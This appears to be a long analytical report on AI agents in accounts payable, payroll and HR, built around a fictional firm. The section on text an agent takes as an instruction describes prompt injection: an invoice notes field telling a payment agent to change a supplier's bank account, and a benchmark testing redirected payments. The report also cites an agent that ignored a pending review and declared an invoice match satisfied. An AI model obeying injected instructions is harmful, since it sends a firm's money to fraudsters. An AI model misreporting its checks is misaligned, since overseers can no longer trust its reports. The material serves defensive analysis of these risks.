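A bookkeeping mistake gives a firm wrong figures, but a mistake in accounts payable (the bills a firm owes its suppliers, and the staff who pay them) can also lose it money. Software vendors promote accounts payable as the best place to start using agents, because the work is repetitive and a person can stop a bad payment before it leaves. That is a good argument for agents that prepare payments, but a much weaker one for agents that send them, because fraudsters already target supplier payments and firms often notice too late to get the money back.

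### From the invoice to the bank

When the steel supplier emails Wexley an invoice, the bill goes through eight steps.

| Step | Check | Authority an agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the invoice's details | Do the lines add up, and has this invoice arrived before? | Draft |
| Identify the supplier | Is it on the supplier list, with the same bank account? | Read; change rules, to add a supplier or edit its account |
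| Match the invoice | Does it agree with the order and the goods received? | Read |
| Record the bill in the ledger | Are the account and the month right? | Post |
| Approve the bill | Did somebody with the budget for it want this? | Draft, if the agent only finds the right approver |
| List the bills to pay | Are they due, and has Wexley already paid any of them? | Draft |
| Release the payment | Do the payees and amounts agree with the approved list? | Pay or file |
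| Compare the supplier's statement with the ledger | Do both firms agree on what Wexley owes? | Read |

An agent can do most of the work of paying suppliers without permission to move money. The two dangerous permissions are editing the supplier list and releasing payments, and an agent with both could add a supplier and pay it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company can lose decades of financial controls by giving one agent access to its email, purchasing, ERP and payment systems.

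### Matching a $4,100 invoice

Suppose Wexley orders 100 steel uprights at $40 each and the warehouse receives 95. The supplier invoices $4,100 for 100 uprights at $41 each. Wexley owes the agreed price for the goods it received, which is 95 × $40 = $3,800. Of the $300 overcharge, $205 is for the five missing uprights (5 × $41) and $95 is the extra dollar on each of the 95 received.

A fixed rule can detect both differences, calculate the $3,800 and put the invoice on hold. But it can't determine whether the five uprights are late or lost, or whether anyone at Wexley agreed to the new price.

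A clerk would ask the warehouse and the buyer, then pay $3,800 or request a $300 credit. That might take 20 minutes, and a busy clerk may pay the full amount, intending to sort it out later.

An agent can do much of the clerk's work by searching the firm's records and email. It might find the delivery note and draft a request for the credit. It might also find an email from the supplier announcing a price rise and conclude that $41 is correct, even though Wexley never accepted the increase for this order. The fixed rule would have kept the invoice on hold. An agent's ability to find explanations is useful when the supplier has a valid one, but it can also lead the agent to accept an overcharge.

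The records can also change while the agent is working. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, includes a task with six supplier invoices, of which the agent must post only those that match. During the task, a correction to one goods receipt removes some rejected units, so an invoice that matched no longer does. An agent that relies on what it read earlier will post that invoice by mistake.

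### How tolerances hide small overcharges

Firms usually set a tolerance, a difference small enough to pay without asking. This makes sense for very small sums. If a clerk costs $30 an hour, a 20-minute query costs $10, so chasing a $4 difference loses money.

Suppose Wexley's tolerance is 3% on price and zero on quantity. The program holds the $4,100 invoice because five uprights are missing. When they arrive a week later, the quantities agree and the price is 2.5% too high, which is within the tolerance, so the program pays $4,100 for goods that Wexley agreed to buy for $4,000. Nobody reviews the extra $100. If Wexley buys 1,000 uprights a month at that price, the unreviewed overpayments add up to $12,000 a year.

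Comparing only the totals is worse. The invoice is 2.5% above the $4,000 order, so it would pass a 3% tolerance even before the missing uprights arrived. At that point, the overcharge was 7.9% of what Wexley owed.

Percentage tolerances also allow the largest overcharges on the largest bills. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a case in which a group of agents checked a $47,832.15 invoice against a contract with 15 line items and found that the supplier had overcharged by $234.18 by applying the wrong service tier. That is about 0.5% of the bill, so a 1% tolerance would have let it through. The system divided the check into eight steps and had at least five agents vote on each. When one agent added up a column wrongly, the others outvoted it. The invoice was chosen to demonstrate the system, so the case doesn't show how often the system misses an overcharge.

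Agents could make querying small differences cheap enough for firms to lower their tolerances. But Wexley could catch the uprights problem without an agent by adding up the differences it has let through for each supplier and having somebody look when the total passes $500.

### The case for starting with supplier payments

Tipalti's *How Finance Teams Can Implement AI Agents Without Losing Control* makes the fullest case for using agents to pay suppliers. Tipalti, which sells accounts payable software, argues that the work suits agents because there is a lot of it, the rules are clear and errors show up before money moves. In a survey of 30 finance professionals that Tipalti commissioned in April 2026, 19 said they would test invoice matching first. Payouts.com, which also sells payment software, makes a similar case, and BCG's forecast of autonomous back-office work includes supplier payments.

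Forrester, a research firm with no payment software to sell, largely agrees. It counts capturing invoice data, handling exceptions and matching among the most valuable uses of AI today, and reports that some companies already have AI doing certain accounts payable tasks from start to finish with little human involvement. But it warns, "Agentic branding is widespread, but real autonomy is not."

A high volume of invoices is as much a reason to use fixed rules as to use agents. Tipalti advertises up to 80% less time spent on accounts payable, but it measured this at companies that had been working by hand. A firm that uses invoice-matching software already has some of that saving.

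The rules are also less clear than Tipalti suggests. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can build useful agents, includes a tool for screening supplier invoices. The model has to question the customer to learn the rule for which invoices to flag. This is realistic, because much of what a payables clerk knows isn't written down.

Written rules can also be out of date. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of agents' failures, gives the example of an agent handling a $45,000 consulting invoice. Its written procedure treats bills under $50,000 as routine, but the company's newer policy requires the purchasing department to review anything over $25,000. The agent looks up the supplier and the order, and the records show that a purchasing review is required and still pending. The agent ignores this because the procedure doesn't mention it. It then declares the three-way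 match satisfied, although its reasoning at that step covers only the invoice and the order. Approval limits are a separate control, but the example also shows that an invoice can match its order when the firm should not yet pay it.

The best argument is that a person can stop a draft. This justifies letting agents prepare payments but not release them, because after release there is no draft left to stop. Tipalti seems to accept this, since it advises starting with an agent that only writes reports. None of the 15 senior finance staff in one of its surveys chose full autonomy. In another, of 500 people who already used or were trying AI at work, 46% wanted full autonomy, though it was the least popular feature on the list.

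### What the 2026 products do alone

| Product | What it does alone | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's invoice agent | Finds the supplier and drafts the bill | New suppliers and the finished draft |
| Tipalti's agents | Read invoices, assign accounts, match bills to orders and suggest an approver | Unusual items and the approval of each bill |
| Payouts.com's Digital Employee | Matches, pays and reconciles within limits the customer sets | Unclear cases and payments outside the limits |

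Payouts.com's product is the clearest example so far of an agent with the authority to pay suppliers. Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, reports that customers can set spending limits and require more than one sign-off for large payments. The product launched in July at no extra charge. The announcement does not include how many customers let it pay bills or how often it has been wrong. The product is evidence that the commitment claim could come true in accounts payable, but not that many firms have given an agent this power.

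Customers can run the agent in "shadow mode" for two weeks before giving it autonomy. That is probably long enough to test it on ordinary invoices, but not on fraud. If Wexley receives four fake requests a year to change a supplier's bank details, there is only about a one-in-seven chance that any will arrive during the trial.

Large companies may go further with systems of their own. The system in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* includes eight accounts payable agents, one of which makes payments and times them to earn early-payment discounts. If Wexley's supplier offered 2% off for payment within ten days instead of 30, paying early would save $76 on a $3,800 bill. But the warehouse or the supplier would have up to 20 fewer days to report a problem before the money left.

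### Fraud against supplier payments

The best official figures on this kind of fraud cover business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hacked or imitated email account to get a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per complaint. Losses rose 10% from 2024. The total includes losses by home buyers as well as fraud in supplier payments, but it leaves out fraud at the many firms that never report it.

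AFP, an American association of corporate treasury staff, surveyed 465 professionals about payment fraud in 2025 (AFP 2026). Of their organizations, 76% had faced attempted or actual fraud, and about one attempt in five succeeded. Among the targeted organizations, 33% reported altered transfer instructions and 26% reported invoice fraud. Most respondents worked at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and 67% of smaller firms reported attacks, compared with 81% of larger ones.

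None of these figures measures how agents perform. The FBI tracks complaints about criminals who use AI, but it has no category for frauds in which the victim's own AI agent sent the money.

### Duplicate payments and false invoices

Suppose the steel supplier emails invoice 1043 and then mails a paper copy numbered INV-1043. A rule that looks for identical invoice numbers will miss the duplicate, but an agent that also compares dates, amounts and items will probably catch it.

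An agent may also pay a supplier twice if it gets an unclear reply to a payment and sends it again. *AGIBenchmark* tests for a related weakness. When the agent posts its first invoice, the system replies only "submitted", and the agent has to check the ledger to learn what happened.

Bank reconciliation won't reveal that Wexley has paid a bill twice if the ledger also shows two payments. The supplier's monthly statement will, because it will show the overpayment.

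The three-way match is a good defense against false invoices for goods, because they have no matching order or delivery. It works less well for services such as consulting, which often leave no delivery record. One AFP respondent described a scammer who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which staff processed, following every approval step. The scammer also asked to change the supplier's bank account, and staff entered the change before the treasury department could confirm it.

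Two experts quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* advise firms to review their supplier lists for warning signs, such as two suppliers that share a bank account, a match that a simple rule can find. One of the experts also recommends keeping the list short and confirming that a supplier is real before adding it. Confirming this matters more now that fraudsters can use AI to forge company documents. When Microsoft's agent offers to create a supplier it can't find, the person who approves the new record has to check more than the paperwork.

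### Changed bank details

The hardest fraud to spot is a genuine invoice with a false account number. *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes an Australian construction firm that paid AU$900,000 on such an invoice in 2024. Criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details on the invoice, which came from the supplier's real email address. The firm's bank recovered most of the money.

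According to SoftCo's *The new face of AP fraud*, a Quebec packaging manufacturer received a real invoice from its insurance broker and, eight days later, an email with new bank details from a domain that looked like the broker's. The firm missed the difference and learned of the fraud more than a month later, when the broker called about the unpaid bill. In a lawsuit filed in May 2026, it alleges that it lost CA$203,664.

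People, not agents, made both payments, but an agent that checked only the bill would have missed the false account too. (The same trick diverts wages when the request appears to come from an employee.)

The usual defense is to phone the supplier on a number from the firm's own records. In AFP's survey, 94% of organizations did this and 63% rated it very effective, the highest rating of the eight measures. One respondent's staff called the number in the fraudster's email instead, and the person who answered confirmed the new account. The organization lost nothing only because its system failed to save the change and a later wire bounced, since the fraudster's account could not accept wires.

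If a criminal controls the mailbox, an agent that checks a new account by searching past emails makes the same mistake as those staff. It can still help by comparing the account on every payment with the one the firm last used for that supplier, and it won't skip the comparison when work is busy. Tipalti sells agents that monitor changes to bank details, and *BILL Unveils New Agentic Capabilities for Finance Teams* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BILL, another payments company, has added features to protect against payment errors. Only 17% of organizations in AFP's survey used AI against payment fraud.

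### Text that an agent takes as an instruction

A clerk who reads "please pay our new account" on an invoice knows that the request comes from the supplier. A language model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's document as text in the same input, and it can mistake the supplier's request for an instruction from the company. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this a prompt injection.

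Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* describes a hypothetical case in which an invoice's notes field contains an instruction for the agent to update the supplier's bank account. Eftsure sells payment verification, so it benefits from this worry, but the mechanism is real. The software allows the change because the agent has permission to make it, and nobody notices until the supplier asks for its money.

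*GreyZone* (2026) tests whether a note in an outsider's invoice can make a banking assistant that pays bills redirect the payment to somebody else. The assistant's instructions require it to ask the user to confirm before it pays. That protects a user who knows who the payee should be, but it gives less protection to a Wexley manager who approves 80 payments at once and would have to notice one unfamiliar account number.

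Limiting what the agent can do is safer than relying on it to recognize an attack. Wexley could have its agent take bank details only from the supplier list and prevent it from editing that list. An attacker might still use a malicious invoice to get the agent to accept a bad match, but could not choose where the money goes. This would cause Wexley little inconvenience, because suppliers seldom change banks.

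Public reports of a real agent paying the wrong supplier are hard to find. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, a list of real incidents, includes a 13-hour disruption to an Amazon cost-analysis system that involved no supplier payment. The *Financial Times* linked the disruption to Amazon's coding agent, while Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. Few firms seem to let agents release payments, and those that do have little reason to publicize a loss, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the agents are safe.

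### When a firm can recall a transfer

A firm's chance of recovering a payment depends on the kind of transfer and how quickly somebody notices. The American rules for the three main kinds follow.

| Transfer | When the sender can recall it | What can stop the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | Freely, if the bank hears in time, before it accepts the order | After acceptance, the bank usually has to agree |
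| ACH, the network for batches of ordinary bank transfers | Within five banking days of settlement, for specific errors | The payee's bank may refuse, or the account may be empty |
| Instant payment | The sender has no right to recall it | The payment is final |

Under New York law (New York State Senate, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*), the sender of a wire that the payee's bank has accepted can cancel it only if the order was unauthorized or if a mistake led to a duplicate, an overpayment or a payment to someone not entitled to the money. Even then, the bank must agree or a rule of the transfer system must allow it. The sender normally covers the bank's costs, including legal fees, even if the attempt fails.

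Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, allows a supplier payment to be reversed only if it was a duplicate, went to the wrong recipient, was for the wrong amount or went out later than intended (*Reversals and Enforcement*). The reversal must be for the same amount as the original. To correct the uprights bill this way, Wexley would have to reverse the whole $4,100 and send a new payment of $3,800, so asking the supplier for a $300 credit is easier.

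The payee's bank has no duty to process a reversal and can return it if the account lacks the money, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). The firm can then try again, but only within the same five banking days, according to The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021). Firms can also ask their bank to request the return of a payment. Since April 2025 the payee's bank has had to report the request's status within ten banking days, according to Nacha (2024), but this rule doesn't require it to return the money.

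Five banking days is short compared with the time it takes to notice a fraud. If Wexley's payment to a false account settled on Tuesday, November 3, the reversal would have to reach the other bank by November 10. A supplier expecting its money on November 3 might not ask about it until December.

Instant payments over the RTP and FedNow networks are final, as Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction* warns customers. A firm that lets an agent pay suppliers could reasonably bar it from using these networks for the first payment to any account.

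Banks can sometimes freeze stolen money before the criminal moves it. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to do this in 3,900 cases, and they froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. These cases were reported while there was still a chance of freezing the money, so the average victim probably does worse. One Oregon city government recovered a wire of more than $6 million partly by luck, because the FBI had gotten the same account frozen a month earlier for another victim.

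In AFP's survey, 30% of organizations that had experienced fraud recovered more than three-quarters of their losses, while 20% recovered nothing. Among the affected organizations with revenue under $1 billion, 24% recovered nothing. AFP advises firms to allow more time before paying. Wexley could do this at little cost by holding the first payment to any changed account for a week while somebody phones the supplier.

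## Running payroll

A firm can't delay wages for a week to check an account by phone, as it can with a supplier's payment, because employees expect the right amount on a fixed day and the tax deposits are due soon afterwards. Vendors are adding agents to payroll anyway, mostly to collect the information that goes into a pay run.

### From timesheet to tax return

A pay run starts with the hours each person worked and anything that has changed since the last run, such as a raise or a new benefit. Wexley pays its staff twice a month. In the first half of November, its new machine operator works 80 regular hours at $24 and five overtime hours at $36, for gross pay of $2,100. The payroll program subtracts a $100 health insurance premium that is exempt from tax, leaving $2,000 of taxable pay.

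The IRS's *Publication 15 (2026)* (2025) sets Social Security tax at 6.2% and Medicare tax at 1.45% for both the employer and the employee. The operator and Wexley therefore each pay $153. If the program also withholds $170 of federal income tax, and there is no state tax, the operator takes home $1,677 and Wexley has to deposit $476 with the government. Wexley reports these taxes every quarter on Form 941 and files an annual return for unemployment tax. After the year ends, it gives each employee a W-2, the form that lists their pay and tax.

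| Step | What fixed rules already do | What somebody still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Collect hours and changes | Import clock times | Missing entries and late raises |
| Compute gross pay | Multiply hours by rates | Which rate applies to a person with two jobs |
| Deduct tax and benefits | Apply the tax tables | Whether a new benefit is taxable |
| Pay staff | Send the payments to the bank | Whether the run is right, and whether changed accounts are genuine |
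| Deposit taxes | Send the amount the program calculated | Whether the money arrived |
| File returns | Fill in the forms from payroll totals | Whether the totals are complete |

Software has done the work in the middle column for decades. Oberndorfer (2026), writing for the payroll company Lano, points out that people still had to gather, clean and check the data by hand, and that agents can now do this work. One agent reminds managers about missing timesheets, and another checks whether a remote worker now owes tax in a different state. A third compares the draft payroll with earlier runs. If someone's net pay has fallen by 25%, it might trace the drop to a health deduction that the program took twice, and prepare a correction.

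Figures from Canada's federal payroll suggest that vendors have picked the right problem. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that in the 2024–25 fiscal year, 29% of federal employees had an error in their basic pay or in their acting pay, which is extra pay for temporarily doing a more senior job. Data entry caused about two-thirds of the errors the auditors examined, and delays in processing changes caused the rest.

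*Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing for Parliament from the department that runs federal pay, Public Services and Procurement Canada, gives a much better-looking figure of 98.4% pay accuracy at the end of 2025. The two figures may be compatible. If 1.6% of paychecks are wrong and errors fall at random, an employee paid 26 times a year has about a 34% chance of at least one error in a year. The department also blames about 70% of overpayments on changes entered or processed late.

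### A $100 benefit left out

An agent that gathers payroll data can also get it wrong. Suppose Wexley starts paying $100 a month for each employee's membership at a nearby gym, which is normally taxable pay. The gym's invoice lists the membership as a "wellness program", so the agent that sets up the benefit puts it in the same category as the health premium. The payroll program applies the tax rules for that category correctly, and as a result it leaves the membership untaxed in every run.

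After six months, Wexley has left $120,000 of wages off its returns (200 employees × $100 × 6 months). The combined rate for Social Security and Medicare is 15.3%, so the missing payroll tax is $18,360. Wexley should have withheld half of that from employees' pay, or $45.90 each, and paid the other half itself. The total would be slightly lower if anyone earned more than $184,500 in the year, because Social Security tax stops there. The total excludes income tax, penalties, interest and the work of correcting at least two quarterly returns.

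Employees are unlikely to report this mistake, because it makes their take-home pay slightly higher. Paychex's *Agentic AI in Payroll Operations* suggests holding any payment more than 10% outside an employee's normal range, but the gym error changes the operator's pay by about 1% at most. After the first run, the wrong amount also becomes part of the normal range.

Someone who knew the tax rules could have caught the mistake in a few minutes when the agent set up the benefit. Paychex lets agents check benefit deductions on their own, and a person reviews them afterwards. That seems reasonable for existing deductions, but adding a benefit is a rule change, so a person should approve it first.

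### Who owes the tax

Wexley would owe the $18,360 even if a payroll company had done all the work. Under American rules, a payroll service provider can prepare paychecks, deposit taxes and file returns for an employer. An employer can also authorize a "reporting agent", a kind of provider that may sign electronic returns (the term has nothing to do with AI). Neither takes on any of the employer's tax liability, according to the IRS's *Third party payer arrangements*. Reporting agents must remind their clients of this in writing every quarter.

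An employer can therefore pay the same tax twice, once to a provider that keeps the money and again to the government. The IRS's *Outsourcing payroll duties* mentions prosecutions of people who posed as payroll providers and stole tax money. It also warns that the IRS can add penalties and interest to the employer's account, and that an employer may be personally liable for some unpaid taxes. Even if the provider compensates the employer for a mistake, the employer still has to pay the IRS, according to Brightmine's *IRS Outlines Proactive Steps When Outsourcing Payroll Functions*, which adds that several federal courts have accepted the IRS's position. The IRS says employers can reduce the risk by using a certified professional employer organization, an outside company that handles payroll and tax duties for its clients' staff.

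These rules apply equally whether a clerk, a program or an AI agent made the mistake. The IRS advises employers to register for its electronic payment system, where they can see 16 months of deposits, and to treat the first late or missing one as a warning sign. Checking deposits would expose a provider that kept the money, but not the gym error, because that error would make the deposit and the return too low by the same amount.

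Vendors' guarantees may not help much either. Intuit's guarantee depends on the customer's information being accurate. If a vendor's agent had collected that information, the vendor and the customer could argue about who was responsible for an error. Intuit's guarantee also doesn't cover the tax itself.

### First or last to automate

PYMNTS argues that payroll leads the back office in AI because its data are structured, its rules are precise and it affects every employee. Most of its evidence comes from companies that sell payroll software or services. One of them, Lift HCM, reports that AI-powered payroll systems reduce monthly errors by an average of 69%. Oberndorfer claims that agents cut the error rate from 2–5% per pay cycle to less than 0.2%, but gives no source. Paychex cites a KPMG estimate that agents can reduce compliance issues by 70%. KPMG also has a commercial interest, since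 it advises companies on adopting such technology.

Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, takes the opposite view in *Payroll AI Requires Six Nines*. It expects payroll to be one of the last major back-office jobs that AI fully automates. It draws on an interview with Nami Baral, the chief executive of the payroll company Niural, who thinks payroll demands 99.9999% accuracy. Baral also has an interest, because Niural gains if customers believe payroll is too difficult for a general-purpose agent. But Baral calls the adoption of AI in payroll "early but inevitable".

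If payroll required six nines, no firm could run it today. Wexley issues 4,800 paychecks a year (200 employees × 24 twice-monthly pay runs), so six nines would mean one wrong paycheck about every 208 years. At Canada's 98.4% accuracy, Wexley would get 77 wrong every year. Even at a 2% error rate, Oberndorfer's low estimate for traditional payroll, it would get 96 wrong. Firms tolerate these rates because people notice many of the errors and fix them.

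Sacra's better argument is that payroll errors cause other errors. A coding agent can fail and try again, while one wrong pay run can lead to underpaid staff, tax penalties and incorrect year-end forms. The longer the gym membership goes unnoticed, for example, the more returns Wexley has to correct. This is a reason to keep a person in charge of releasing pay and filing taxes, but a much weaker reason to keep agents away from timesheets.

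The products mostly follow that division. The agents from Rippling, Intuit and Gusto all leave a pay run for a person to approve. Paychex also wants a person to approve bonuses, off-cycle payments and changes to employee records. It is less clear about garnishments, because its table lists garnishment updates among the tasks where an agent recommends and a person approves, while its text lists garnishment handling among the tasks a person must decide.

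Lano's design goes furthest toward autonomous payroll. In Oberndorfer's outline, a person approves the unusual cases, then an agent pays staff and files the tax documents. Oberndorfer also insists that a person keep absolute approval power, so it is unclear whether anyone approves an ordinary paycheck.

Payroll therefore looks like an early use for agents that gather data and prepare drafts, and a late one for agents that release money. PYMNTS and Sacra disagree less than their titles suggest, because PYMNTS describes product launches and Sacra describes full automation.

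Payroll could also stop needing approval even if no agent has the power to pay. Intuit's tax software already pays and files for customers by following fixed rules, without asking each time. Suppose Wexley set its payroll program to release wages automatically once all exceptions were resolved, and let an agent resolve them. Although the agent's official job would only be to correct hours, it would in effect decide when the wages went out and how much some people got.

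### What Phoenix did to Canada's public servants

Canada's Phoenix pay system shows how badly payroll errors can affect a whole workforce. Phoenix was ordinary rule-based software, and many of its problems came from how the government introduced it.

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees. It expected to save about C$70 million a year, largely by replacing some 1,200 pay adviser jobs with 550 jobs at a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), a report by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, describes what followed. In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that the system would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive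 pay, and later canceled a pilot in one department.

On February 11, 2016, the consulting firm Gartner advised the government to start its new payroll system, Phoenix, in a few departments with simple pay and to run the old system alongside it. Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on February 24 and in the other 67 on April 21.

About 30% of employees had an error in their pay on April 6, 2016, and 51% had one in the pay issued on April 19, 2017. By the end of June 2017, underpayments and overpayments totaled more than $520 million, and more than 494,500 requests were waiting. Some employees got no pay at all, and the government offered emergency salary advances. Since October 2021, the department has stepped up its efforts to recover overpayments from current and former staff.

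By June 2025 Phoenix had cost more than $5.1 billion, according to a senior official quoted in The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named ‘Ava’*. That is about 73 times the annual savings the government had expected. Phoenix's replacement, Dayforce, will cost at least another $4.2 billion, according to a preliminary estimate that excludes departments' own switching costs. In *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, the public-service union PSAC objects to a recommendation by Canada's Treasury Board to stop publicly reporting Phoenix's costs.

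On March 25, 2026, ten years after the launch, the Pay Centre still had 206,000 transactions waiting, 92,000 of them more than a year old. The number of these old cases had fallen by 6,000 in the previous month. At that pace, clearing them would take until about mid-2027. The original target was March 2026.

The auditors found 233,653 late cases on September 30, 2025, affecting 133,619 employees, and about 7% of the cases were more than six years old. The department's figures from six days earlier come to about 186,000. One reason for the gap is that the department stops the clock while it waits for documents from other departments and while its staff check their work, even though employees are still waiting. A vendor could make an agent look fast in the same way, so firms should ask how long a pay correction takes from the employee's first request.

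In June 2025 the Canadian government assigned an AI virtual assistant, known as Ava or AIVA, to help clear 160,000 cases from its pay backlog over 15 months. The assistant takes the simpler cases and leaves the complex ones to people. An adviser still reviews and approves every case, according to *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, a Public Services and Procurement Canada page updated in August 2026. In early testing, 30 advisers using the tool processed more than 4,300 transactions over a few months, according to iNFOnews, or about 143 each.

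The backlog has shrunk since then, but it's hard to tell how much the assistant contributed. The Pay Centre processed 28% of transactions through automation in the month to April 23, 2025, before the assistant took on this job, and 24% in the month to March 25, 2026. People still handle most Phoenix cases, but the fall in automation doesn't show that the assistant failed, because the department may count a case as manual if an adviser approves it.

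### Which of Phoenix's causes agents would repeat

Cutting staff before the savings arrive is the mistake firms are most likely to repeat. Before centralization, each Canadian pay adviser handled an average of 184 employees' files, and the department expected Phoenix to raise that to 400. In July 2015, before Phoenix started, advisers in Miramichi were managing only about 150. The executives kept their target and went ahead with plans to double the Pay Centre's load. A firm with a new payroll agent could make the same mistake if, after a few error-free pay runs, it let go of the only clerk who understood its pay rules, such as why the night shift earns an extra dollar an hour.

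Payroll suits parallel runs better than bookkeeping does, because contracts and tax law usually allow only one right figure for someone's pay. Paychex recommends comparing an agent's output with the existing process for two or three pay cycles. For Wexley that is a month and a half at most, which could easily miss year-end forms, annual bonuses and a dismissed employee's last paycheck. Canada now plans to compare pay in Dayforce with pay in Phoenix over several pay periods before it moves anyone to Dayforce.

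An agent would also have to work with bad records. In January 2016, departments warned that errors carried over from the old system put hundreds of employees at risk of being paid incorrectly or not at all. An agent might spot some errors like these, but simpler tools that don't use AI can help too. Phoenix's executives dropped some functions, including emails reminding employees to act on pay requests. Between 2024 and 2025, the government introduced automatic emails telling managers about overtime and leave that need their approval.

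Gaps in what the software can do may be harder to detect when an agent runs payroll. When Phoenix couldn't process retroactive pay, the requests piled up in a backlog that auditors could count. An agent that meets a case it doesn't understand may produce a plausible amount instead. The firm would then have no backlog to show that something was wrong, and it would find the errors one at a time, if employees noticed them on their payslips.

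Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Lessons Learned and Applied to HR and Pay Transformation* (2026) acknowledges that Phoenix also had no workable way back to the old system. A firm can switch off an agent much more easily, but this only helps if it still employs someone who can do the work by hand. Adding an agent to an existing payroll program also doesn't change how the program calculates pay, so Phoenix's missing calculations are a poor guide to what would go wrong with an agent.

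### Wages sent to the wrong account

Criminals can steal wages by getting an employee's bank details changed in the master data. Someone writes to Wexley's HR coordinator in the machine operator's name, from an address that looks right, and asks for future pay to go to a new account. If the coordinator makes the change, the next run sends the criminal $1,677, and Wexley still owes the operator the wages. As with a false supplier account, the manager who approves the run sees nothing unusual.

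This fraud should be easier to catch than one against a supplier, because most people notice missing wages on payday. That leaves time to request a reversal within the five banking days that ACH rules allow, though the criminal may have emptied the account by then. The sums are also smaller than the average loss of about $123,000 in business email compromise complaints to the FBI. Nobody seems to publish a good total for diverted wages, and IC3, the FBI's center for reporting internet crime, doesn't list them separately among its ten costliest crime types.

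Agents that handle employees' requests could make it easier to steal wages. An HR coordinator at a 200-person firm may know the employee's voice, or can walk over to the factory floor and ask. An agent that takes requests by email has only the message and the records to go on.

An agent with permission to edit payment details can also redirect everyone's wages at once. If an attacker tricked such an agent into changing every employee's account at Wexley, and everyone took home as much as the operator, one payday would send $335,400 to the wrong accounts. Gusto's "always allow" setting may already give an agent this permission.

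Wexley could prevent most of this with ordinary rules. It could accept new bank details only from employees who have logged in themselves, and text the phone number already on file about each change. It could also stop the pay run if more than five accounts had changed since the last one, or if two employees shared an account. Some couples who work together share one, so a person would have to check each shared account.

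## HR records and decisions about workers

A worker whose wages go to the wrong account usually finds out on payday. Many other mistakes in an employee's file never change a payslip, and a manager may act on such a mistake months later without the worker knowing it exists.

HR departments keep records and make decisions about people. Record-keeping includes address changes, leave balances and onboarding (setting up a new employee's paperwork, accounts and training). Decisions include screening applicants, rating performance, scheduling shifts, discipline and dismissal. HR departments use these records to make decisions, so an agent that only keeps records can still affect workers. Vendors present most of their HR agents as record-keepers or assistants, which can make them sound safer than they are.

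| Record an agent may keep | Decision that may later rely on it |
|---|---|
| Reason for an absence | Whether to warn or dismiss someone |
| Start date | Who qualifies for leave, or who goes first in a layoff |
| Job title and skills | Who turns up in a search for promotion candidates |
| Hours a person can work | Who gets the weekend shifts |

If someone at Wexley approves a bulk correction by Rippling's assistant that changes a worker's title from "machine setter" to "machine operator", that worker won't appear when a manager later searches for setters to promote.

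### From a leave code to a final warning

Suppose a welder who has worked at Wexley for six years sometimes has to take a parent to dialysis. The Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA), a US federal law, lets the welder take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for this, a day at a time if necessary. The HR coordinator approved the leave in March and put the paperwork in a confidential folder, because federal rules require employers to keep medical certificates apart from ordinary personnel files.

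In the fall, Wexley lets an agent record absences. On October 6 the welder texts, "Dialysis day, back tomorrow." The agent can read texts and shift schedules but not the confidential folder. It finds no leave booked for that day and codes the absence as personal. It does the same on October 20.

Wexley's HR program adds one point for each personal absence in the past 12 months. At four points it sends a written warning, and at five it prompts the manager to consider a final warning.

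| Date | What happened | What the HR program did | Points on file | Correct points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October | Two ordinary absences | Added two points | 2 | 2 |
| October 6 | Protected leave | Added a point | 3 | 2 |
| October 20 | Protected leave | Added a point and sent a written warning | 4 | 2 |
| November 9 | The welder overslept | Added a point and referred the case to the manager | 5 | 3 |

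The manager opens the file, sees five absences and an earlier warning, and issues a final warning. FMLA rules forbid employers from counting protected leave under an attendance policy like this one or holding it against a worker in a disciplinary decision. Wexley has therefore broken the law, although the manager and the program both followed company policy.

The agent only had authority to post absences, but by doing so it started a disciplinary case, because the attendance rule turns recorded absences into penalties without anyone reviewing them again.

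A clerk could have made the same mistake, but the coordinator who approved the leave would probably have remembered the dialysis. The agent had only the records it could open. Confidentiality protects the welder's privacy, but it also hid the evidence from the agent and the manager. Wexley could fix this without AI. The coordinator could mark the welder's file "check with HR" without giving a reason, and the program could hold any absence by a marked employee until the coordinator has coded it.

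A high average accuracy would hide this kind of error. Suppose Wexley's staff have 1,000 unplanned absences a year, of which 150 are protected. If the agent codes every ordinary absence correctly but miscodes one in ten protected absences, it makes 15 errors and is 98.5% accurate. All 15 errors affect workers with a legal right to the leave, probably the same few people, since someone caring for a sick parent may be away every other week. If the agent also follows precedent, as with the forklift loan, its first wrong code makes the next one more likely.

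### Scoring job applicants

Independent tests of agents that keep HR records are hard to find. Researchers have studied hiring much more, partly because hiring software is now used on such a large scale. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications.

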